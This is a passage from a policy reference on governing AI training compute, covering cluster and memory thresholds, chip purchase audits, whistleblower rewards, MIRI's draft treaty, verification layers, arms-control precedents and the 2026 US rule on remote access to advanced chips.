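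Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require location verification for advanced chips that American companies export. It is unclear how far the bill had progressed by December 2026. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so a domestic reporting regime would need a separate law to cover chips that stay in the United States.

### A memory threshold beside the compute threshold

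Cluster thresholds have so far measured only how fast a group of chips can compute. But training also needs memory, because the chips have to hold the model's parameters while adjusting them. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an owner can assemble a cluster of them that stays under the threshold but holds a much larger model than the rules' drafters expected.

MIRI's proposed treaty requires registration of clusters faster than 16 H100s. MIRI has revised it to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. To stay under the memory limit, a developer avoiding registration would have to train a smaller model than it wanted or split the model between sites, and both options waste compute.

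Rahman calculates that under the new limit, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a hidden run at the EU threshold would cost roughly 50 percent more. According to the MIRI article, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of hidden frontier-scale training. Both cost estimates come from the same simulation, but they may refer to runs of different sizes.

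The lower figure, an increase of 50 percent, would still change some decisions. It would raise the total from $31 million to about $46 million, and the extra cost of hiding from about $20 million to about $36 million. The invented resident firm had $30 million to gain from avoiding the rule, so it would now report even with no chance of detection. The invented front company would also report, because it too would lose money by hiding.

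Like the original estimate, this assumes that someone is looking for unregistered clusters.

Rahman expects the extra burden to be small, because ordinary research workstations and many standard servers have less memory than the limit. But the paper is inconsistent about the limit, recommending 1,280 gigabytes and later describing the rule as covering clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more. Newer chips also have more memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is about as fast as 18 H100s and has 1,536 gigabytes, so a small laboratory with just one would have to register under the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

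Limits this low suit a treaty meant to stop almost all large training. A domestic regime concerned with intermediate actors could raise both limits and keep the ratio of 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. If it required registration above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the matching memory threshold would be 80,000 gigabytes, far more than most university groups own. But higher limits would make hiding cheaper, since evaders could use larger sites.

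### Auditing purchases

An actor that buys chips leaves records with the seller, the bank and the shipping company. An authority could require dealers to keep records of large sales, then compare those records with the clusters buyers have registered. A company that had bought 3,000 chips and registered a cluster of 1,000 would have to explain where the other 2,000 were.

Rahman compares this to the way anti-money-laundering staff find people who split up cash deposits, and thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars by private companies in a market economy are easy to detect. A hidden run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, would need about $441 million of hardware under the treaty's limits. But nobody has tested how well such audits would work, and the claim is less convincing for a run at the EU threshold, because many technology companies could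 spend $31 million on servers without their bank finding it unusual.

Audits would miss chips that an actor bought abroad or before the rule began, and would have trouble detecting second-hand sales between private parties. A registry that required sellers to report transfers would fill some of these gaps. Ansari also describes research that used customs data to identify hidden supply chains through third countries.

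The harm to honest buyers depends on whether investigators repeat the mistakes of the cash seizures described earlier. A laboratory might have an innocent reason for buying chips in several batches, such as a grant that arrived in instalments. Investigators should ask for an explanation before penalizing the laboratory or taking equipment it needs.

### Paying insiders to report

Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware, so they could begin before a registry is complete. The usual model is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The programme pays people who report a violation 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation.

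The more people who know about a hidden run, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each of n insiders has the same chance r of reporting in a year, and all of them decide independently, the chance of at least one report in t years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ

The rates below are invented.

| Insiders | Yearly chance that each one reports | Chance of at least one report in two years |
|---|---|---|
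| 20 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 10% |

In the last row, a state has cut the yearly chance with threats, surveillance or appeals to patriotism. A project with 500 insiders is then harder to expose than a private one with 20.

The invented resident firm reports only if the chance of detection is above 25 percent, so 20 insiders would not deter it, but about 29 would if the authority acted on every report. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, which would make it very unlikely that everyone stayed silent. But in Rahman's simulation, a run at the EU threshold needs only a few dozen sites, which a small, loyal team might manage. Whistleblower rewards may therefore be weakest against the smaller projects that intermediate actors can afford. A memory threshold would help, because an evader would need five times as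 many sites and therefore more staff.

The formula overstates the chance of a report because it assumes that insiders decide independently. Colleagues share an employer, loyalties and often the same fears. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a project's leaders have chosen their staff so carefully that nobody will ever report, and that otherwise each insider has a 1 percent yearly chance of reporting. The average rate is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of a report from 500 insiders over two years falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent. Some employees may also not know what they are working on. A technician who maintains a few machines might not know that they are used for a large training run.

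A reward also has to be worth the risk to the person's career. At the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. An engineer who earns more than that in a year might not risk being shut out of the industry for it. If the authority could seize and sell $31 million of undeclared hardware and base the reward on the proceeds, the same rates would yield $3.1 million to $9.3 million. Large rewards may attract false or exaggerated reports, so the authority would need staff to check each report before taking action that could disrupt an honest company.

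In the United States, the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the SEC's model to AI chips by rewarding people who report violations of export controls on them. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in 2025, and according to Rahman the Senate had passed it by May 2026. Its later progress is unclear, and it may not have become law by December. The Act would not reward someone who knew only about an unreported training run on legally purchased hardware, and Rahman proposes a parallel programme to cover that case.

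### How the measures compare

Rahman rates how well several measures would work against state and non-state actors, and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
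| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements. They also put every non-state actor in one category, so a hobbyist collective with $100,000 gets the same rating as a front company with $500 million. The "high" rating for whistleblowers is probably too generous for an intermediate actor with a small team. Rahman doesn't rate aggregation rules, customer identification or purchase audits separately, and discusses inspections mainly as a treaty measure.

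Rahman also rejects monitoring internet traffic, which would be easy to evade, and capping the speed of internet connections, which would burden the whole population. Cloud providers are better placed than internet companies to monitor traffic because they know which customer is using which machine.

A registry could deter front companies by raising their possible losses, beyond any effect it has on detection. If the law allowed the authority to confiscate any unregistered cluster above the threshold, the invented front company could lose $33 million instead of $2 million, assuming it kept $31 million of hardware in the country. With $10 million to gain from hiding, it would report if it thought the chance of detection was above about 30 percent. To confiscate the chips, the authority would need to know where they were, but not who owned the company. If the company kept the chips abroad,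 its possible loss would still be $2 million.

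## Which actors could a treaty constrain?

A treaty binds governments, which must in turn bind the people and companies under their authority. A company that trains a model the treaty forbids breaks its own country's law only if that country has passed one implementing the treaty. Other members can complain to the government but usually have no direct claim against the company. The treaty therefore constrains a private developer only as far as its government enforces the rules, and constrains that government only as far as others can detect and penalize a breach.

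The deterrence condition applies at both steps. The invented resident firm reports only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 25 percent, so it would report if its government had a 40 percent chance of catching it. Suppose the government stopped looking, but foreign intelligence agencies still had a 10 percent chance of noticing the run and the government acted on half of their warnings. The firm's chance of being caught would fall to 5 percent and it would hide the run, even though its finances and the treaty had not changed.

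### How a member state can fail

A government cheats when it runs a forbidden project itself or directs a company to do so. The evader then controls the police and the chip registry, and no domestic court will impose a fine. The only possible deterrents are penalties from other countries, such as sanctions or an end to chip supplies. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but an international investigation found its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack.

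A government can also fail to comply because it cannot police its territory. It may want to comply but have no record of chip imports, no trained inspectors, or no law that lets officials enter a private data centre. Threats do little to help such a government, but money, training and visiting inspectors might.

Other governments could police their territory but choose not to investigate. A government might hope to benefit from a private project and still be able to deny knowing about it. Authorities can also hold back out of caution. Japanese police were slow to investigate Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, partly because it was a registered religious organisation.

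When a government fails to report a cluster on its own soil, other treaty members may not be able to tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do so. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a host government should usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its silence could indicate complicity. That inference is reasonable for a rich country with a chip registry but unfair to a poor country without one. Other members could test it by offering help, since a government that lacks inspectors has good reason to accept, while one that would rather not know about violations has a reason to refuse.

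### A proposal to ban large training runs

The most detailed draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, and a technical body would run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

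| Activity | Rule in the draft | Lowest cost affected |
|---|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | None |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | $14,000 |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | $140,000 |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | $1.4 million |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Registration and a monitored site | $500,000 |

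The run costs use the illustrative rental price given earlier, and the cluster cost is Scher and colleagues' estimate of the 2025 price of 16 H100s. The memory limit comes from MIRI's 2026 amendment, described earlier.

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology. Without an exemption, a university group spending $14,000 on a run would need approval from both governments.

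Most of the internet training runs described earlier fall in this range. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval. Open Athena's run, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. The draft also restricts research into distributed methods that would let developers train outside monitored sites.

### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. So they set the ban at a level of compute they expect to be safe with 2025 algorithms, leaving some room for error. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit.

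The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using fast 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. On the slower assumptions used earlier in this reference, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold but would need years to reach the banned one. Few individuals own 16 H100s, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident.

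Like any fixed compute threshold, these limits would weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The authority would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that it could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

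The treaty's purpose matters as much as these calculations. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligent system built anywhere would endanger everyone, so they can't accept even one violation by a small group. A treaty meant only to stop the United States and China from racing each other could set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP and ignore universities, startups and most intermediate actors.

A treaty that covers small clusters also relies on every government to find them. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. Yet the treaty text gives each government only 120 days to find all these clusters and move them to declared sites. On that timetable, even a diligent government would break the treaty. Other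 members could then struggle to tell cheats from governments that needed more time.

The most useful tools for finding small clusters also belong to domestic authorities. For clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, Scher and colleagues rate as very useful both undercover operations against illegal chip dealers and payments to owners who hand over their chips. They give undercover operations no role in international verification, because running one in another country would violate its sovereignty. Satellites can find large sites abroad but not a few servers in an office. If a government chooses not to look for small clusters, outsiders can do only part of that work in its place.

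### What the six verification layers would reveal

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, ask how states could check each other's compliance without exposing commercial or military secrets. Their working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. They divide the task into checking that declared computing was reported honestly and was lawful, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. An evader will choose the route with the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden clusters, a rational evader would hide a cluster and face a 20 percent risk of being caught.

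Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed. They don't rate the layers by class of actor, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how each layer works.

| Layer | How it works | Private project in a cooperative state | State's own project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work that owners can't secretly alter | Likely to reveal misuse of registered chips | Weak if the state can tamper with the chips |
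| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Likely to reveal misuse at declared sites | Useful at declared sites only |
| Physical sensors | Analysts compare power use and other readings with the declared work | Likely to reveal misuse at declared sites | Useful at declared sites only |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Good for large teams, weak for small loyal ones | Uncertain, because the state can threaten staff |
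| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Useful if the government makes staff attend | Weak if the state chooses and prepares the witnesses |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Possible, but agencies may not be looking | Probably the best chance of finding a hidden site |

The layers that use hardware work best against private companies. A government can order a company to install monitoring devices, send inspectors to check them and punish tampering. But a government that is itself evading the treaty controls the building and perhaps the factory that made the chips. Taps and sensors also provide no information about a site where nobody has installed them. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, or building chips that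 block forbidden work. Either approach would miss the chips already in use unless it were extended to them.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size, while Rahman rates them low against states. Foreign inspectors have few other sources inside a secret project, so one informant could be extremely valuable. To encourage reports, Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, but not payments, which governments might see as bribing citizens to betray their country. I'd give more weight to Rahman's rating for a small military project and to Scher and colleagues' for one that needs thousands of civilian staff.

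Most of the hardware for verifying a treaty isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari finds that, of 20 hardware mechanisms, those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. He also argues that they don't have to be unbreakable if inspectors can see when someone has tampered with them.

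Until the necessary verification technology exists, a treaty would depend mainly on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that visits to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology. But a visit needs the host's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that depend on such access from those a country can use alone, such as satellites. A cheating government can obstruct the methods that need access far more easily.

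Baker and colleagues also meant their verification methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A run at the limit Scher and colleagues propose needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. The six layers could therefore work as designed and still miss many of the runs that the treaty would forbid. They suit frontier companies, large state projects, and intermediate actors near the top of their budget range.

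### What nuclear inspectors look for

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The IAEA's standard agreement with these countries aims for timely detection if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of this material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

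The nuclear safeguards system is designed to detect a government that might divert nuclear material from its own civilian industry. Each government keeps accounts of its material, and the IAEA checks them against measurements, seals and cameras. Private operators matter because they hold the records and the material. Preventing theft by criminal groups is mainly the government's job. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone.

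A compute treaty could adapt the idea of a significant quantity by defining it as the number of missing chips that would allow a dangerous training run. It would also face the problem of measurement error. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even when everyone is honest. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually, but there are millions of them and many have already changed hands.

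The nuclear system also offers a model for including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### How the chemical treaty handles private actors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to a reporting rule for industry. It requires declarations from plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold ranges from 1 kg to 1 tonne for one group of dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use, and is 30 tonnes for another group that industry uses in bulk. Companies report to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the OPCW sends inspectors to some of the plants.

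These thresholds might not expose a terrorist group making a few kilograms of poison. To cover private actors, the convention requires each member to criminalize the banned activities for everyone on its territory. The United States did this through a 1998 law and Commerce Department regulations. A private group therefore faces its own country's police and courts, and its chance of being caught depends on how good they are.

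Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member government of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, and the suspected government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so. Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared being wrong, revealing their intelligence sources or provoking a request in return.

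Scher and colleagues borrow the challenge inspection but with a different voting rule, which favours the most powerful suspects. Their draft gives a government 24 hours to open a suspected site and allows up to 20 such inspections a year on its territory. Each needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and the other country could still gather intelligence, but it would not learn what was in the building. The chemical weapons rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, would constrain a major power better.

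### Why the Security Council added Resolution 1540

In early 2004, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya with equipment through private companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts. Much of this trade exploited weak national export laws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could do little to prevent it, because the treaty imposes duties on states and Pakistan had never joined.

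The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member without asking each to sign. The resolution bars states from helping non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, secure dangerous materials and control exports. A state that fails to police private actors therefore breaches its own duties, even if it has joined none of the weapons treaties.

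More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have since sent at least one report on what they have done. The Council has extended the mandate of the committee overseeing the resolution until 2032. In its reviews, the committee has found more laws in place than in 2004 but uneven progress, with many states still lacking some of the required controls. The committee can match governments that need help with others willing to give it, but it has no inspectors and can't impose penalties.

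A report about a law is weak evidence that anyone enforces it, and nobody can count the weapons that the resolution kept from terrorists. The resolution's record suggests that a similar rule for AI could help governments that lack laws or expertise, but would do less to constrain a government that passes the required law and then ignores what happens in its data centres.

### What inspections have achieved

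*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, concludes that AI agreements would need strong verification, possibly including on-site inspections. Inspectors have been good at confirming what governments declared. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most were destroyed. In 2023, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared chemical weapons stockpile.

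New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections in the first nine years, close to their combined maximum of 324. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so there were none for most of the treaty's last six years. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

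A similar gap would be more serious for AI. If each run took 100 days, a state could finish ten during a three-year pause. Automatic monitoring at declared sites would reduce the risk, but a government that has expelled the inspectors might also disconnect their devices.

Inspectors have been much less successful at finding what governments hide. In the 1980s, Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while the IAEA inspected its declared material, and the scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to search for undeclared activity. Scher and colleagues point out that the agency has also relied on intelligence from its members, including on North Korea's undeclared plutonium and Iran's undeclared enrichment.

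Inspectors need such leads because random visits would be far less effective than visits guided by reliable tips. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a small cluster, and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. If one building contains a secret cluster, they have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If an evader has spread a run over 30 of the buildings, the chance that inspectors visit at least one rises to about 46 percent, but they would still have to connect it to the others.

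### Could a major power hide a project?

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would probably notice a large secret project, because such a project would need many chips and researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so agencies could watch for experts who suddenly disappear from public work. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about detecting large violations if governments first invest in better verification technology.

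Scher and colleagues list covert projects by member states among the ways their proposed agreement could fail. A government could sabotage its own search for chips, and they acknowledge that a smaller effort might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They and others who are optimistic about a treaty are therefore assuming that a covert project would be above a certain size and that the count of the world's chips would be complete enough to expose it.

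Epoch AI estimates that there are 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The table shows how many H100s each run would need for 100 days in one place. Comparing these figures gives a sense of how complete that count would have to be.

| Training run | H100s needed | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 1.8% |

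A count that was 99 percent complete would miss about 157,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, a government that held all of them could complete a run five times California's threshold, but not a 10²⁷ FLOP run. To rule out a run at the treaty's limit, the count would have to be more than 99.99 percent complete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, or about 0.6 to 6 percent of the total. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the problem doesn't shrink as new, registered chips become a larger share of the stock.

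A state that secretly broke the treaty would also have to hide the site housing its chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 34 times the proposed limit. If their estimate is right, a state that kept below that size could exceed the limit many times over with a fair chance of staying hidden, but it would struggle to hide a project comparable to the largest training runs of 2026.

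How much a state would gain from a secret training run depends on how large a run others may legally do. If the law allowed runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, a secret run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ would produce a model weaker than companies could train openly, so the state would gain little by cheating. Under a limit of 10²⁴, the same run could produce one of the most capable new models in the world. A stricter treaty therefore covers more small actors but also gives states more reason to cheat, and states are the actors its inspectors are least able to stop.

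## What is left to export controls, intelligence and diplomacy?

A government outside a reporting regime has no duty to report, and no foreign court can fine it for training a model. A front company working for that government is almost as safe from penalties. Some private developers are also hard to penalize because they live, bank and keep their chips in another country. Better detection won't deter any of these actors, because the loss an authority can impose on them (S) is close to zero.

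Export controls, intelligence and diplomacy depend less than reporting rules do on what an actor would lose by breaking the law. Export controls can keep chips from an actor that does not care about the law. Intelligence agencies can find undeclared projects, although someone else has to act on what they find. Diplomacy and threats can influence governments, including those that only host someone else's project.

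### Denying chips instead of asking for reports

Export controls bind the seller, so an authority can punish a seller that breaks them even if it has no way to penalize the buyer. Sellers such as Nvidia and the large server makers have assets and reputations to lose.

Export controls work best against actors that need imported chips. China is a partial exception because Huawei designs AI chips and Chinese factories make them, though these chips have lagged behind Nvidia's. Export controls don't stop a front company from buying chips inside the United States and keeping them there, and they can't recall chips that an actor already owns. Even where they work, they may only delay an actor, as Sytsma argues of measures that raise the cost of a capability.

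The policy behind a control can also change. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some sales of chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen remote users.

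For several years, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. A US rule of October 2023 restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and that data centres in the region sold computing time to Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally.

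Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were another gap in export controls. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. This left doubt about whether sales to those subsidiaries still needed a licence. BIS confirmed a year later that they did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had left the United States in the meantime.

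### The US rule of November 2026

BIS dealt with the renting of computing power in an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries a significant volume of computing power. The listed countries are Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Europe. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

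"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 H100s. According to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed the threshold.

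Renting that many for a year would cost about $13 million at the illustrative price used earlier. They would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, just under the EU's model threshold. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers at the lower end of the intermediate class. The cluster threshold in President Biden's revoked order was about 130 times higher. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

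The threshold measures the capacity customers can use, so a provider doesn't have to work out whether a job is training. This avoids the problem of disguised training but also affects companies that rent chips only to run finished models. BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exception by requiring a licence after 90 days.

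BIS also counts capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system. A digital connection is enough to link sites, so the definition suits distributed training much better than the one in President Biden's order. It may still miss a customer that rents from several unrelated providers. Lawyers describe the total differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that companies covered by the rule receive, while Katten advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group.

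### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a company that sells servers to a foreign data centre to find out how the data centre checks its customers. These checks should establish whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

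This puts pressure on front companies in a way that a reporting rule can't. The invented front company could ignore a duty to report because it had only $2 million to lose. Under the November rule, the server maker and the data centre could lose far more, so both have reason to turn away a customer whose owners they can't identify. A front company with convincing false papers might still get through.

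The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers that ship without a licence must tell buyers about this requirement. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't explain how BIS will judge applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies but gets no licence in time.

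The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sales to BIS every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

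These reports amount to a partial chip registry. BIS could use them to learn how many chips an American cloud company had bought for Malaysia in a given month, and could later ask to see those chips. The reports do not cover what anyone does with the chips, and they omit chips that arrived before the rule took effect.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips they hold have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore rent a large cluster in Virginia, while a Malaysian provider would need a licence to offer it a similar one. The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on exporting model weights, which BIS had never enforced. An actor that obtains the weights of a capable model may not need a large cluster.

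### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had maintained for years that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2009 advisory opinion to that effect, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS acted without the new law it had asked for.

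BIS answers that it is regulating what happens to the chips. When a data centre begins to use them for a restricted purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the foreign country, which the export rules already cover. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule always covered some rentals. On this reading, chips exported to a third country were "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule in this way to disclose it. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review expects them to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

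The objection is strongest where BIS requires a foreign operator to get a licence for a service that uses chips it already owns. Conditions on new sales look safer, because export law has long let BIS control goods by end use. If a court rejected only the licence requirement for services on chips already owned, BIS could still refuse new chips to operators that kept serving listed customers. An operator that needs new hardware every few years would have a good reason to comply anyway.

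Politics could settle the question before a court does. BIS (2026) described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Congress could later pass a law that explicitly gives BIS the power.

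### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. Both figures are consistent with Scher and colleagues' estimate of between 100,000 and 1 million H100s in total.

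The smuggled chips went to many buyers, but a training run at the EU threshold would take only about 2 percent of 140,000 H100s. Smuggling therefore weakens export controls against intermediate actors more than against a project trying to match the largest American runs.

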